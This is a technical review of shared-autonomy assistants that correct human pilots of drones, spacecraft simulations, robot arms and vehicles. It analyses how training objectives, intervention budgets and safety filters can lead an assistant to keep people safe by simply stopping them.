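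The saving also depends on how long the person persists. Suppose the driver gives up after five steps and releases the controls. The command is then zero, so keeping the vehicle still needs no further correction. The total penalty for standing still remains at 5, half the penalty for helping the driver past the obstacle. The same can happen with a drone. In the code that Schaff and Walter released, the middle of the thrust stick's range produces 1 g of thrust, enough to hold a level drone up. A pilot who lets go of the sticks is therefore commanding something close to a hover, and an assistant that makes the drone hover has almost nothing to correct.

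Models that imitate people who flew without help have no examples of an assistant blocking the pilot in their data, so they are unlikely to imitate giving up. An assistant trained with these models therefore probably won't learn to keep its corrections small by making people give up. After training, however, a designer could misread records from real users, because small average corrections could mean either that the assistant rarely interfered or that people stopped trying.

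An assistant can also satisfy a limit on the average return by stopping the driver on only some trips. Suppose a crash scores −100, everything else scores 0, and a driver without help crashes on one trip in five, for an average of −20. If the designer sets the limit $d$ to −5, the assistant can meet it by holding the vehicle still on slightly more than three quarters of the trips and doing nothing on the rest, since a quarter of −20 is −5. The driver loses most of their trips and still crashes on one in five of the others. The penalty on corrections is large for this strategy if the driver pushes hard, but much smaller if the assistant picks the trips on which the driver pushes gently.

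### Experiments with simulated pilots

Schaff and Walter tested their method on three tasks. In Lunar Lander, the pilot uses two thrust controls to land a small spacecraft between two flags on uneven ground. In Lunar Reacher, the pilot flies the same spacecraft to a target in the air. In Drone Reacher, the pilot uses four controls to fly a quadrotor to a floating target through random gusts. In all three, $R_{\text{general}}$ penalises crashing and flying out of bounds. It also includes a *shaping term*, an extra reward that guides learning, for flying slowly and staying upright or level. The two spacecraft tasks add a small penalty for using fuel.

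They used three kinds of simulated pilot. The laggy pilot is an expert program that repeats its previous action with probability 0.8. The noisy pilot is an expert program that takes a random action half the time. The cloned pilots are the copies of human novices. They trained a separate assistant with each kind, then tested each pairing of pilot and assistant for 1,000 episodes.

In Lunar Lander, the assistants usually helped a lot. The assistant trained on the noisy pilot raised the laggy pilot's rate of landing between the flags from 39% to 83% and cut its crash rate from 57% to 7%. The same assistant raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 20% to 87%. The cloned pilot's crash rate fell from 99.6% to 1.5% with its own assistant, but its success rate stayed at 0.3%. The other 98% of its episodes ended with neither a crash nor a landing between the flags. The spacecraft may have been hovering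 when these episodes ended, or it may have come to rest away from the flags, which also ends an episode.

Drone Reacher produced a much clearer trade of progress for safety. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate.

| Assistant | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Cloned pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 / 0.234 | 0.772 / 0.212 | 0.018 / 0.900 |
| Trained on the laggy pilot | 0.060 / 0.008 | 0.008 / 0.075 | 0.005 / 0.183 |
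| Trained on the noisy pilot | 0.700 / 0.202 | 0.917 / 0.002 | 0.004 / 0.758 |
| Trained on the cloned pilot | 0.686 / 0.200 | 0.868 / 0.002 | 0.003 / 0.001 |

With the assistant trained on the laggy pilot, the laggy pilot almost stopped crashing, but it also almost stopped reaching the target. The share of its episodes that ended in neither a success nor a crash rose from 9% without help to 93% with it. An episode ends when the drone reaches the target, crashes, leaves the area or runs out of time, so most of the 93% were presumably timeouts. The noisy pilot did even worse with this assistant, with its success rate falling from 77% to under 1%.

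Schaff and Walter describe the assistant as a strong stabilising force that prevents crashes but also reduces successes. Of the three assistants, it let the laggy pilot reach the target least often, yet it earned that pilot the best average reward, −0.3, compared with −21 for each of the others and −24 for no assistant. A designer who chose by average reward would therefore have picked it.

The results with the noisy pilot are the main evidence that the method can work on this task. Two of the three assistants cut this pilot's crash rate from 21% to 0.2% and also raised its success rate. A size penalty can therefore produce an assistant that prevents almost all crashes without stopping the pilot, at least when the pilot's mistakes are random and half of its commands come from an expert.

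### Experiments with people

For the human studies, Schaff and Walter used the assistants they had trained on the cloned pilots. Sixteen people flew the two spacecraft tasks. Each person tried the real assistant and a placebo that never changed a command, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants practised first without an assistant and then with the one they were about to use. They flew 20 test episodes of each task with each assistant, then rated both assistants on a five-point scale.

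The assistant raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount for every participant in both Lunar Lander (largest p-value about 0.00001) and Lunar Reacher (largest p-value 0.004). The Lunar Reacher result is good evidence that the assistant was not steering towards a landing, because it had trained only on Lunar Lander and the new task sent people to places such as the top corners of the screen. Participants also rated it above the placebo, which did nothing, for helpfulness, responsiveness, trustworthiness, collaboration and consistency.

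Another 16 people flew the drone. Success rates rose overall and crash rates fell, but the benefit was less even across participants. Seven had significantly more successes, and 11 had significantly fewer crashes. Participants rated the assistant higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and collaboration, but Schaff and Walter report no such difference for responsiveness or consistency. Many participants said that the assistant overrode their commands to stabilise the drone, and this led to more timeouts.

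The human pilots were still better off with the assistant than without it, so this was only a partly trivial solution. The assistant sometimes kept a drone safe by preventing it from reaching the target in time, although the pilots' successes in other runs suggest that there was often a safe way to get there.

### Why the drone assistant held its pilots back

One explanation is that the surrogate pilots used in training differ from real ones. Schaff and Walter found that the choice of surrogate has a large effect on the assistant, and concluded that the surrogate needs to be similar enough to the pilots the assistant will later meet. They also list the need for a model of the human as a limitation, especially since people adapt to their assistants. Walter's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago later wrote in *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments* that a poor surrogate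 can produce assistants that are incompatible with real pilots, as it had found in 2020.

Schaff and Walter do not apply this explanation to the timeouts, but it fits the human study fairly well. The cloned drone pilots crashed in 90% of their episodes, so it makes sense for an assistant that trains with them to override most of their commands. Someone who has practised and knows how to reach the target needs less correction, but the assistant has learned to correct much worse pilots.

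A mismatch between the training and test pilots cannot explain the result for the laggy pilot. That assistant was trained and tested with the same pilot, and the success rate still fell from 68% to 6%. Something in the objective, or in how the program optimised it, must have allowed this outcome.

The shaping term is a plausible cause of the timeouts, although this is an inference that Schaff and Walter don't make. They say that the term rewards low speed and level flight, and that they added it to encourage exploration. A quadrotor has to tilt to fly sideways, so a drone that is slow and level is close to hovering. The reward counts towards the return $J$, so hovering could help the assistant reach the threshold $d$. In Lunar Lander, rewarding the same behaviour does less harm, because a good landing is slow and upright.

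The shaping term is not a complete explanation either, because the assistant trained on the noisy pilot presumably had the same reward and still raised that pilot's success rate to 92%. People also did well in Lunar Reacher, where the task was to reach a target but the spacecraft assistant's reward favoured slow, upright flight.

A laggy pilot may be particularly hard to help with small corrections. It sends a new command about once every five steps and repeats an old one in between, so a tilt that was right a moment ago can continue until the drone flips over. The assistants trained on other pilots did not prevent most of its crashes. If the laggy pilot's return could exceed $d$ only with heavy stabilisation, the multiplier would have kept rising and the penalty on corrections would have lost most of its weight. This is speculation, but a designer could test it by retraining the assistant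 without the shaping term and with several values of $d$, while recording $\lambda$.

### What the reviewers wanted to see

The Robotics: Science and Systems conference published Schaff and Walter's paper together with its reviews. The reviewers liked the idea and the human experiments, but one called the baseline weak because the human studies compared the assistant only with no help. Another suggested two more demanding comparisons, one with an assistant that intervenes at random about as often as the real one, and one with an assistant that intervenes exactly when the real one does not.

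These comparisons would have been useful for the drone. An assistant can prevent many crashes by damping every command, dangerous or not. If random interventions had reduced crashes and increased timeouts about as much as the learned corrections did, the timing of those corrections would have contributed little. A comparison with a plain stabiliser would also have tested whether the timing mattered.

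The reviewers also asked what weight each part of $R_{\text{general}}$ had, whether the results were sensitive to those weights, and how Schaff and Walter had calculated the shaping terms. All three questions matter for judging whether the reward favoured hovering. The final version of the paper describes the shaping terms in words but gives no weights.

In the version the reviewers read, participants said that the drone assistant "responded slowly to user commands". One reviewer wondered whether the program was slow or the experiment included a delay, and another asked why the problem arose with the drone but not the spacecraft. The final version instead attributes the timeouts to the assistant overriding participants' commands in order to stabilise the drone, but does not explain why this happened mainly in the drone task.

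One reviewer suggested training a single assistant on all the simulated pilots, which might have made it more robust. This would help with mismatch, but it would not fix a reward that favours hovering.

### Assistants without a surrogate pilot

Walter's group later tried to do without both the surrogate and the reward. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model to generate actions, using recordings of desired behaviour. Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, work by gradually removing noise. When a pilot sends a command, the assistant adds some random noise to it and then removes the noise step by step, which moves the command towards the actions in the recordings.

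As the amount of noise increases, the result moves further from the pilot's command and closer to the recordings, until the assistant can no longer tell what the pilot wanted. To limit how far the result can move from the command, Yoneda and colleagues apply a bound that Meng and colleagues derived for a program that turns sketches into realistic images. The bound, which tightens as the noise decreases, limits the correction directly, whereas Schaff and Walter's method penalises corrections but doesn't rule any out.

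This design also changes how a trivial solution could arise. If everyone in the recordings flew to a target, the assistant is unlikely to produce an endless hover, because it would look nothing like the recorded behaviour. If the recordings contain a lot of waiting, the assistant could still pull a pilot's command towards a stop. The designer also needs good recordings, which may be hard to get for tasks that people struggle to do. *FlashBack* (2025), which develops a faster assistant of this type, uses simulated pilots only to test the assistant at scale. Its recordings for three simulated tasks come from expert programs, with 200,000 steps per task.

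### Better surrogate pilots for a real robot

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the learned correction and changed the surrogate. Their robot arm performs tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance, such as pushing a peg into a hole, meshing gears or threading a nut onto a bolt. They argue that a recording-based assistant requires an expert to begin with, and that a robot with an expert program would need a human pilot much less.

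While an assistant is learning, its corrections push the robot into positions that never appeared in the human data. A cloned pilot's neural network, trained on only a few minutes of that data, often predicts badly what a person would do there. Sha and colleagues therefore use a surrogate that replays real commands. It searches less than five minutes of recordings for the commands closest to the arm's current position, orientation and grip. It picks one at random, favouring the closest, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that recording. Occasional bursts of smooth noise make the surrogate less predictable.

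They compared this with a cloned pilot in simulation. Apart from the pilot, the two assistants had the same training. The scores below measure how far the arm got with each task over 1,000 trials, not how often it succeeded. A score of 1 means the arm completed the task.

| Pilot and assistant | Gear meshing | Peg insertion | Nut threading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned pilot, no assistant | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
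| Cloned pilot, assistant trained on it | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Cloned pilot, assistant trained on the replay pilot | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Replay pilot, no assistant | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Replay pilot, assistant trained on the cloned pilot | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Replay pilot, assistant trained on it | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The assistant trained on the cloned pilot made that pilot worse at all three tasks. As with the laggy drone pilot, a mismatch between training and testing cannot be the cause, because the pilot was the same in both. Sha and colleagues suggest that the corrections took the pilot away from situations in which it could succeed. The assistant then collected only the general rewards, such as those for keeping the gripper upright and the contact forces low, and never learned to earn the reward for success. This is close to a trivial solution, and it appeared even though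 the training rewarded success and penalised timeouts.

So a surrogate can cause the problem either by differing from the real person or by being so poor a pilot that the assistant never discovers a more helpful policy. The remedy for the second case is to train the assistant with a pilot who gets close enough to success for its help to make the difference.

Sixteen people then used the system on a real robot arm. Twelve novices did gear meshing or peg insertion, and four experienced operators threaded nuts, with 5 to 10 attempts per method. Across the tasks, the assistant raised success rates, by up to 30% in nut threading, and generally shortened successful attempts. In gear meshing, novices did better with it than with an assistant trained on a cloned pilot, and they rated it higher for following their intent.

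The project page for *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* compares the same person's attempts with and without help. With help, success at nut threading rose from 40% to 100%, and average times fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds for gear meshing and from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds for peg insertion. With five attempts per method, the rise in nut threading would mean three extra successes, so the times and the overall results are more informative than the nut-threading percentage.

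The evidence has other limits. All the participants were male students, and unlike Schaff and Walter's participants, they knew when they had help and what it was supposed to do. This may have influenced their ratings, though it is less likely to explain why more nuts ended up on bolts. Sha and colleagues also assume that people behave the same way with an assistant as without one. If someone learns to push harder against the corrections, or leaves everything to the assistant, the recordings no longer match their behaviour. *Adaptor* (2026) addresses variation between operators by adding random noise to a simulated operator during training, which improved results with operators the system had not seen. The noise covers a wider range of habits but doesn't reproduce how a particular person adapts.

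### A fixed penalty beside a reward for the task

Sha and colleagues' assistants know the task, so their results do not show that goal-agnostic training works for these tasks. Each assistant receives 30 points when it first succeeds and loses 50 if it drops the object or runs out of time. An assistant that holds the arm still until time runs out therefore loses 50 points and misses the 30 for success, so it scores badly whatever the pilot does. The penalty on corrections is only 0.1 times their size at each step. The designer fixes this weight in advance, whereas Schaff and Walter's multiplier adjusts the balance during training.

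Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also combine a fixed penalty with a reward for the task. Their assistant estimates the person's goal and mixes the person's input $h$ with an expert's action $w$:

$$a = (1 - \gamma)\,h + \gamma\,w$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the expert's share of control, not a discount factor. The reward subtracts $1.5\gamma^2$ at each step, so the penalty is 0.06 for a share of 0.2 and 1.5 for full control. The penalty depends on the expert's share and not on how much the action changes, so full control incurs the same penalty even when the expert and the person agree.

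Farhadi and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time and retrained the system. Without the penalty, the assistant helped too much and its final performance fell. Removing the reward for progress towards the goal reduced performance the most. They measured performance by cumulative reward, which is a weak basis for comparison if removing a term also changes the score. Still, the two terms serve different purposes. The penalty keeps the expert from taking over, but even an expert with full control heads for a goal, so taking over does not by itself leave the person stuck.

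They also criticise Schaff and Walter's approach for lacking a principled way to increase help when a person is struggling badly. The criticism is partly fair. The multiplier allows larger corrections when the return is too low, but it sets one penalty weight for all the training pilots. An extra unit of correction is therefore penalised equally for someone who can barely hold the joystick and for an expert who needs a small nudge. The struggling person's inputs may also be the weakest, in which case the assistant is penalised least for stopping the person who most needs help to move.

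## Limiting when and how often the assistant overrides

A designer can restrict when or how often the assistant may override the person, instead of penalising the size of its corrections. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed an early rule of this kind in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their assistant lets a person's action through unless it is much worse than the best one available.

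### A tolerance for imperfect actions

The assistant learns a function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then measures each action against the worst one, and accepts those that come close enough to the best action $a^*$:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a'), \qquad \text{accept } a \text{ if } \; Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\, Q'(s,a^*)$$

The assistant executes the accepted action most similar to the person's. In Reddy and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, a pilot has six actions, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the side engines (left, right or off). Similarity is the number of these two settings that match. The tolerance $\alpha$ sets which actions are accepted, and runs from 0, where the assistant always takes the best action, to 1, where it never interferes. Reddy and colleagues set it by hand. For their study with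 people, they chose 0.6 to suit the game's difficulty and the average player's skill, and dropped it to 0 whenever the player pressed no keys.

The return includes a task reward with two parts. One penalises speed and tilt. The other depends on whether the run succeeded, which the person can report at the end, for example by pressing a button. The assistant therefore has an incentive to reach a destination, even though it has no list of destinations.

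With this help, a laggy simulated pilot crashed in 19% of episodes instead of 75%, and its success rate rose from 15% to 29%. The share of episodes ending in neither a crash nor a success rose from 10% to about 53%. Some of those were probably landings away from the flags, and others timeouts. Twelve people then flew 30 episodes with the assistant and 30 without, and all of them succeeded more often and crashed less often with it. But they found that it stabilised the spacecraft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. Schaff and Walter's drone pilots made a similar complaint two years later.

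If the score counts only collisions, the rule can stop a driver from driving on an open road. Suppose the car can stay put, creep or drive on, with collision risks of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. If a collision scores −1, subtracting the worst value leaves 0.001, 0.0005 and 0. At a tolerance of 0.6, an action needs at least 0.0004, so the driver may creep but not drive on. Driving on fails at any tolerance below 1, because the subtraction gives the worst action a value of 0.

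If the driver could also steer into a wall, with a certain crash, then driving on would score 0.999 out of 1 and pass easily. Reddy and colleagues wanted a test whose result would not change if someone rescaled all the values. The drawback is that a one-in-a-thousand risk can block a driver as firmly as a certain crash if no available action is worse.

### Budgets and penalties for interventions

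Schaff and Walter minimise corrections while keeping the return above a threshold. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, turn this round and maximise the return while limiting the number of interventions:

$$\max_{\pi_a} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t I(a^a_t, a^h_t)\Big] \le c$$

Here $I$ is 1 when the assistant's action $a^a$ differs from the human's action $a^h$ and 0 when they match. The designer no longer has to work out what return to ask for, and a user can understand a request such as "override me on at most one step in ten".

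The strictest version is a budget. The assistant starts each run with $b$ overrides, and the number left is part of the state it observes, $(s, a^h, b)$, so it can learn to save them for when they matter. Once the budget is gone, the person's action always goes through. During training, any further attempt to override also loses $\lambda$ points:

$$R_b = R - \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } b = 0 \text{ and } a^a \ne a^h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

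A softer version has no cap and instead penalizes every override, including the first, so the reward becomes $R - \lambda I$. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the goal square is worth 10 points and each water square is worth −10. At a high penalty, the assistant overrides a simulated walker only when the walker is about to step into the water. At lower penalties, it also steers the walker towards the goal.

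Choosing $\lambda$ takes a good understanding of the reward, so they also let the training program adjust it. The user picks an acceptable intervention rate $c'$, and after each step the program updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(c' - I)$$

With $c' = 0.1$ and a step size of $\eta$, an override raises the penalty by $0.9\eta$ and a step without an override lowers it by $0.1\eta$. In theory, the penalty settles when the assistant overrides on one step in ten.

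### Results in Lunar Lander and Super Mario

Tan and colleagues tested all this only with simulated users. In Lunar Lander they used a laggy pilot, a noisy pilot, one that did nothing, and one that fired only the side engines. In the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, where the player runs right towards a flag, they used a noisy player. They trained 10 assistants for each setting and ran each for 100 episodes.

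The fixed penalty did best. In Mario it came close to the optimal return while overriding on only 21% of steps, and it beat Reddy and colleagues' tolerance rule in almost every comparison. But the Mario result is weak evidence that the penalty would keep an assistant from stopping a vehicle to satisfy a safety constraint. The game's reward already penalises standing still, so an assistant that froze Mario would have scored badly even without a limit on interventions.

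The budget did extremely poorly with the laggy pilot, which takes far more steps to finish a game than the other pilots. A budget of 50 overrides covers a quarter of a 200-step game but only a twentieth of a 1,000-step game. This is a problem for an assistive device because slow users often need the most help.

The self-adjusting penalty had the opposite problem. It produced high returns and frequent interventions almost regardless of the rate the user asked for, even at settings of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Tan and colleagues accept that it cannot serve someone who wants very few interventions, and explain that the assistant still overrides whenever the benefit exceeds the current penalty. But with $c' = 0$ the penalty can only rise, so with enough training it should eventually exceed the benefit of any override. Perhaps training ended before it rose that far.

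It is unclear how far any of these results would carry over to people, especially because people, unlike simulated pilots, may get annoyed when an assistant keeps taking over.

### Counting interventions and measuring them

Suppose a driver sends (0, 0.6), a moderate push straight ahead, for 100 steps. The table compares three things an assistant might do.

| Assistant's behaviour | Interventions | Total size of corrections |
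|---|---|---|
| Takes 0.02 off the drive command at every step | 100 | 2 |
| Cancels the command for 5 steps in the middle of a junction | 5 | 3 |
| Holds the car still throughout | 100 | 60 |

If only the number of overrides counts, a slowdown that the driver would hardly notice is as bad as never moving, and twenty times worse than a halt in the middle of a junction. A penalty for each override also does nothing to keep the override small. This matters little in a game with six or twelve possible actions, but a car's controls are continuous, so overrides can vary widely in size. Drivers seem to care about size too. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) found in a racing simulator study with 83 participants that people felt more in control with smooth, small changes than with full overrides at the last moment.

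Counting interventions has the advantage of protecting a person with weak hands as much as anyone else. If the driver sends only 0.05, the corrections needed to hold the car in place have a total size of 5 instead of 60, but the number of interventions is still 100.

A budget also quickly ends a hold that would otherwise be permanent. If the assistant acts ten times a second, a budget of 50 runs out after five seconds of continuous overriding, and the driver regains control of the car. Unfortunately, the budget runs out just as fast when the hold is needed because the person has no safe way forward. The rider who kept pressing the joystick at the edge of the stage would have gone over after five seconds.

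A penalty per override doesn't limit the number of overrides, so the assistant can keep holding when it needs to. But if the person soon gives up, the total penalty for stopping them is still small. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for each override, and the driver would crash on one trip in five. Letting the driver go has an expected penalty of 20. If the driver releases the controls after five blocked steps, holding the car has a penalty of only 5. Helping the driver scores better than holding the car only if the assistant can make the trip safe with fewer than five overrides, or if the reward also includes something for arriving.

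### Overriding only when every goal agrees

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* argues against penalising all interventions alike, because only unnecessary ones do harm. In its method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), a diffusion copilot of the type Yoneda and colleagues developed proposes an action, and a separate test compares it with the pilot's. The assistant overrides the pilot only if its own action is better for every goal the pilot might have. IDA uses neither an intervention budget nor a penalty.

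The test relies on an expert program that knows the goal. Let $Q^{\pi_e}(\tilde s, a \mid g)$ be the return if the vehicle takes action $a$ now and the expert then takes over and pursues goal $g$, where $\tilde s$ is the state without the goal. For a finite set of goals $G$, the copilot's advantage is

$$A(\tilde s, a_c, a_p) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\Big( Q^{\pi_e}(\tilde s, a_c \mid g) - Q^{\pi_e}(\tilde s, a_p \mid g) \Big)$$

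where $a_c$ is the copilot's action and $a_p$ is the pilot's. Each goal contributes +1 if the copilot's action is better and −1 if it is worse. The assistant intervenes only when $A = 1$. For a continuous range of goals, McMahan and colleagues sample 1,000 of them, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

For example, a driver near a junction might be going to the shop (straight on), the school (left) or the station (right). The driver pushes forward, and the copilot proposes a brief pause. The values below are invented.

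| Goal | Pause | Push forward, road clear | Push forward, lorry crossing | Push forward, drifting slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 9 | 10 | −90 | 8.8 |
| School | 7 | 6 | −90 | 5.8 |
| Station | 7 | 6 | −90 | 5.8 |
| Advantage of pausing | | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

On the clear road, pausing is better for the two goals that need a turn but worse for the shop, so the assistant does not intervene. When a lorry is crossing, pausing is better for all three goals, so the assistant intervenes.

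In the last column, the driver is drifting a little, as an unsteady driver often does, and pausing beats this by only 0.2 for the shop. The sign function discards the size of the difference, so the assistant pauses just as it would for the lorry. Pausing also looks good only because the formula assumes that the expert drives from the next step onwards. But the same driver pushes forward again, drifts again, and gets another pause. If the copilot keeps proposing pauses, the car can stand at the junction indefinitely, even though each decision passes the test.

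How often this would happen depends on the copilot. The copilot learns from recordings of an expert, so it should rarely propose a stop that the expert wouldn't make. This problem does not seem to have happened much in Lunar Lander. Each cell in the simulated results below gives the percentages of successes, crashes, and episodes that ended in neither, in that order.

| Assistant | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
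|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 76 / 3 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| Diffusion copilot, always on | 75 / 3 / 22 | 92 / 0.7 / 7.3 |
| Fixed penalty (Tan and colleagues) | 58 / 4 / 38 | 76 / 8 / 16 |
| IDA | 83 / 3.3 / 13.7 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

The penalty-trained assistant used a simpler network than the diffusion copilot. With a copilot of that simpler type, the every-goal test still did better, with success rates of 83% and 96%.

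In a second task, pilots controlled a simulated arm to touch targets. A noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with IDA, and none with the always-on copilot. A perfect pilot hit 18.8 a minute alone and also none with the always-on copilot. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the copilot could not infer the target's location from the pilot's inputs.

Eight people with no experience of the task then flew Lunar Lander, with 90 episodes in each condition and a limit of 30 seconds per episode. They didn't know which condition they were in.

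| | Success | Crash | Timeout | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The always-on copilot had the fewest crashes, partly because it often prevented people from landing. With IDA, people crashed more than twice as often as with the copilot, but almost all of their remaining flights ended between the flags. They also rated IDA as easier and felt more in control. IDA intervened mostly at the start, after a random push had destabilized the spacecraft, and near touchdown. The study had only eight participants, but the difference in timeouts is large, and it is the best human evidence here that choosing when to intervene can prevent a partly trivial solution.

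McMahan and colleagues also prove two guarantees. With a nearly perfect pilot, the combination does at least as well as the pilot alone, and with about the worst pilot possible, it does at least as well as the copilot alone. Most users fall in between, where the theorem only limits how much return the pilot can lose by using IDA:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \beta D R$$

Here $\beta$ is a weighted intervention rate, $D$ is the average difference between the copilot's and the pilot's choices, and $R$ is the range of the reward at one step. With a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in the bound is 9,801. No two policies can differ in return by more than $100R$, so the bound is informative only if $\beta D$ is below about 0.01. For very poor pilots, the guaranteed performance is no better than the copilot's, and in the arm task the copilot alone would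 have guaranteed nothing.

### When the person carries on afterwards

The assumption that an expert takes over after each override has a measurable cost in chess. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, compared two ways of replacing a player's move. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. Their alternative looks for the largest gain if a person of the same rating plays on:

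$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s)$$

The first term is the expected result after move $a$ when the human policy $\pi_H$ continues, and the second is the expected result with no override.

Twenty players played 600 games from positions where a model predicted that the move chosen for a human would beat Stockfish's move by at least 20 percentage points. Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after the moves chosen for a human, and at the lowest ratings the gap exceeded 35 points. Above 2000 there was no difference. In simulations from random positions instead of these hand-picked ones, the gap was just over 2 points for weak players and 0.3 for strong ones.

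On this measure, pausing the drifting driver gains nothing, because the same driver continues afterwards and has lost time. The assistant would therefore not pause the car. However, the calculation assumes that overrides are rare. In simulated games, Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the assistant overrode more than about half of a weak player's moves, or more than about 5% of a strong player's. The method also needs a model of how the person behaves. Narayanan and colleagues trained theirs on 256 million chess positions, and nobody has comparable data for a wheelchair rider.

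### What the rules need to know about the task

Each of these rules needs information that a rule against collisions doesn't provide. Setting a budget requires a rough estimate of how long the trip will take, and setting a fixed penalty requires an estimate of how much an override is worth. Reddy and colleagues' assistant learns from the person's verdict at the end of each run. IDA needs the most, since it requires both a set of possible goals and an expert that can pursue all of them.

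IDA can work with a set of goals that is somewhat wrong. The noisy pilot in the arm task still hit 2.9 targets a minute when the assistant used made-up goals, and 2.4 when the expert's values came from training on only five targets. A missing goal could matter more on the road, where the assistant might block a turn into a petrol station because the turn serves none of the listed goals. Adding goals makes the assistant less likely to override, and a single goal that favours a dangerous action is enough to prevent the assistant from overriding it.

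The reward for reaching those goals is harder to do without. Suppose a designer gives only the rule against collisions, and staying put on an open road is safer than driving by 0.001. A penalty of 0.01 per override would still keep the assistant from holding the car, because that is more than the whole risk of the journey. The every-goal test would not stop it from doing so, because the shop, the school and the station all have the same values when only collisions count. Staying put is then slightly better for each goal, so the assistant may cancel every push the driver makes.

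## Safety filters and the places where the smallest correction is a full stop

A *safety filter* checks each command and changes it only if it would lead to a violation. It doesn't alter a safe command to make it safer, so a driver's commands on an open road go through unchanged, even those the every-goal test would have cancelled. Near obstacles, a command can fail the check, and the filter may then again replace it with a full stop.

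### Taking over at the last moment

One design leaves the person in complete control until the last moment at which a backup controller can still prevent the violation. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter. They start from a margin $m(x)$, which measures how far the state $x$ is from a violation. For their racing car, it is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller, and it turns negative when the car leaves the track or hits the opponent. The *safety value* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that lies ahead if the car does everything it can to stay safe:

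$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ m(x),\; \max_u V(x') \Big\}$$

Here $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ after the input $u$. A car five metres from a wall has a margin of 5, but its safety value is negative if it is going too fast to stop in time.

The filter computes $V$ at each step and passes the driver's input through unchanged while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter discards the input and executes the *fallback*, the action with the highest safety value. For a car that can only brake in a straight line, $V$ reaches zero when the distance to the wall equals the stopping distance, which is 10 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

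The fallback's objective doesn't discourage standing still. Suppose a slow wheelchair that can stop instantly has reached the edge of the safe set, where the margin is zero. An action's value is the lowest margin from the present onward, so it can't exceed zero. Backing away, sliding along the edge and staying put all score zero, which is the same tie that a plain rule against collisions produces.

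### Limiting how fast a vehicle approaches danger

A *control barrier function* lets a filter start earlier and change less. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then looks for the command closest to the person's that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

$$\min_u \; \|u - a_h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

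The person's command is $a_h$, the executed command is $u$, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under $u$. The vehicle may approach danger quickly when it is far away, but the permitted rate shrinks with $h$ and reaches zero at the edge, so the vehicle can't cross it. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, explain that a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter less restrictive but more short-sighted, while a smaller one makes it more cautious.

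If the vehicle moves with exactly the velocity it receives as a command, standing still always satisfies this constraint, because $\dot h$ is then zero and $-\alpha h$ is zero or negative. The filter therefore always has at least one permitted command, a full stop. It stops the vehicle only if no other permitted command is closer to what the person asked for.

### A point that runs into a disc

Take a point that moves with the commanded velocity and a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Let $h = |x|^2 - 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The person holds the joystick straight ahead, which commands a speed of 1 directly towards the centre of the disc. At a distance $r$ from the centre, moving inwards at speed $v$ changes $h$ at the rate $-2rv$, so the constraint becomes

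$$v \le \frac{r^2 - 1}{2r}.$$

| Distance from the centre | Highest permitted speed | Executed speed | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The filter starts to brake at a distance of 2.41 and slows the point toward a stop at the edge of the disc. The point never quite reaches the disc, but five seconds after braking starts it is less than 0.02 away and moving at a speed below 0.02.

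The vehicle is at rest although the person is still commanding motion, which engineers call a *deadlock*. There is open space on both sides of the disc, so the stop is trivial if the person wants to get past.

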